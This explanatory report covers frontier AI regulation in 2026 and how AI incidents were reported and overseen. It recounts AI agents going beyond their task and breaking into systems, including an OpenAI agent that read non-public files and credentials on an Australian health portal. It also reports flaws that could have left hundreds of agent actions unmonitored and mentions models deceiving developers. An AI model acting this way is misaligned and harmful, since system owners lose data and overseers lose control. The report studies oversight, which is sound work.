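The European duties are the broadest because they require developers to produce information as well as hand it over. A developer whose model could pose "systemic" (large-scale) risks must evaluate it, attack it in tests to find its weaknesses and document any serious incident. Most of these duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that models on the market before the duties began have a longer transition period. Two models from one company may therefore face different deadlines.

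The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers, and if the answers are not enough, the office may evaluate the model itself.

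The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its requests for information. By 9 October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Two days later, the Commission was still reviewing replies and had found no breach of the law. It is building secure test facilities so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and in an extreme case it could order a model off the market.

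The EU's rules are less clear about models that a company has not released. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or tests. A developer could argue that the Act did not cover an experimental model it never sold, and no court has yet settled this.

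With no federal statute, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering internal use. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use themselves, including unreleased ones. The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU €600 million for a violation that would carry a fine of at most $1 million in California. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

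OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an external auditor and reviews by each board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also promised to keep their tools from breaking into other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the standards "morally binding". The audits may produce useful information, but the accord gives the government no right to read them.

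### How long the 2026 incidents took to report

On 24 September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The files held aggregated data, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

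News reports usually give the delay as 84 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in America, to 10 September, the date in Australia. Emails that the government later tabled in parliament allow a more precise account, given here in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
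| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw that the agent used | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI safety institute have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |

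OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened the time it took to notice, which was the longer part. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard after 57 days. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have heard after 69.

The government was partly responsible for the remaining 12 days. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that colleagues had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts (Dar, 2026, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*). But the company had a better route. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before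 the email (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September, even though they had already read the email. The portal and its server records belonged to the government, but Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion. Officials also had to work from OpenAI's account, which changed. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. On 29 September it wrote that the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics", as quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. The company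 also disclosed activity on three other agencies' websites.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, was the first to notice that it had been breached in July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A regulator relying only on developers' reports would have learned of the attack after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

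Anthropic said at the end of July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to the Financial Express article *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission was days away from being able to fine them, which may have encouraged them to report promptly. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to The Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google's confirmation came about four months after the break-ins, but it is unclear from the dates alone when Google noticed them.

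The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads the wrong files on a statistics website but injures nobody would probably not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which many developers have signed, comes closer to covering such a case. It asks developers for a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Someone would still have to decide whether the Australian breach was serious, and Albanese called its effect on privacy minor.

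OpenAI published its own disclosure framework on 16 September, six days after the email. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible but sets no deadline. Kwon told the Australian inquiry in October that OpenAI would now tell the affected parties at once and was searching its records back to November 2025 for other cases. "It is better to inform, even with partial information," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

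### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could read training records and talk to staff, so they might find things that tests of the finished model would miss.

OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary. The company said it had fixed the flaws that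 affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One researcher each, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
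| Publication | A broad summary, with no right to reveal what OpenAI had removed | Its own findings; it may dispute removals in public | Two reports; it may explain how removals affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most generous so far. The six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two tiers with less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's permission to publish.

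UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank inspectors work for the government, which sends them whether or not the bank approves, and they can report what they see to people with power over the bank. METR's researchers are there because Anthropic invited them, and officials will learn only what METR publishes unless it briefs them separately.

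The choice of evaluator also matters. Anthropic's first evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic had already set up a joint business group in 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. This rule would exclude Accenture but leave the work to a few small nonprofits, and nobody has yet settled who should pay them.

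OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. These projects address useful questions, but the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of what Altman promised, because they are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

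Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

Employees may also be wary of talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, such a dispute will make it harder for evaluators who depend on candid conversations to have them.

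### Whether access should be compulsory

Supporters of compulsory access point out that a developer can now decide which government sees a model, who evaluates it and what the evaluator may look at. Their best example is the Commission's fruitless meetings about Mythos. Developers with something to hide also have the most reason to refuse access, so a voluntary system may work worst in the most important cases. The general arguments that compulsion treats competitors alike and prevents sudden withdrawal also apply here.

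Developers may also make fewer voluntary promises. After the November 2026 US elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told clients to expect more congressional investigations and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. This is sensible advice for a company, because an investigator can hold a broken promise against it. But if every developer follows it, the public will learn less unless the law sets a minimum for disclosure. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

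The developers' main objection is that an evaluator could pass their trade secrets to a rival, but evaluators often need to see those secrets. To find out why a model learned to get around restrictions, for instance, someone may have to study how the company rewarded it in training, which is also what a competitor would most like to copy. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that the conflict is manageable for most purposes, since it gives METR access to nearly everything except the models' design and a few protected categories. It does not show that trade secrets would be equally safe with officials from several governments, who might later take jobs in the industry.

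A government could also lose the information to thieves or spies. In May, journalists asked the Commission how it would protect access to a model like Mythos, and its spokesman gave no specifics. The worry is reasonable because the American health department launched its hospital data platform without basic security checks, and an AI agent got into an Australian government portal while looking for spending figures. But an agency can test a model without taking a copy away, either on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did with devices that never left the building, or in a classified facility, which the American agreements allow.

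The hardest objection to compulsion is that governments lack the capacity to use what they would receive. An American centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head could not read billions of logs even if a developer handed them over. The EU added 38 people to its AI Office in the summer of 2026, and they oversee companies from start-ups to the largest developers. Defenders of compulsion can reply that an agency learns by doing, as the OCC did when it took a year to find out which mortgage data to ask for. They can also reply that a few people can read a report of a serious incident in a few days, whereas testing every new model requires a laboratory. Limited capacity is therefore a weak argument against requiring developers to report incidents, though it is a strong one against requiring them to open everything.

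Mandatory reporting could also backfire, because a developer that must report every danger it finds can avoid reporting by looking less hard. The EU addresses this by requiring developers to run tests as well as report the results. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes an Australian parliamentary committee's proposal to bar regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it has to report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. Companies would then have less to fear from reporting early, though the rule would do little for a developer worried mainly about its reputation.

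These proposals are part of a larger plan. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the OpenAI breach. It intends to create an AI safety regulator and to require prompt incident reports and independent evaluation of models. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* adds that developers would have to keep safety controls at every stage of a model's development. The government had not said how many days developers would have to report an incident, and none of the plan had become law by early December.

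Australia faces a further difficulty because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. The committee wants embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and it suggests that developers training models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would spare Australia the cost of placing its own staff in San Francisco, but its officials would rely on what foreign institutes chose to share. The American centre had already stopped publishing its reports on models.
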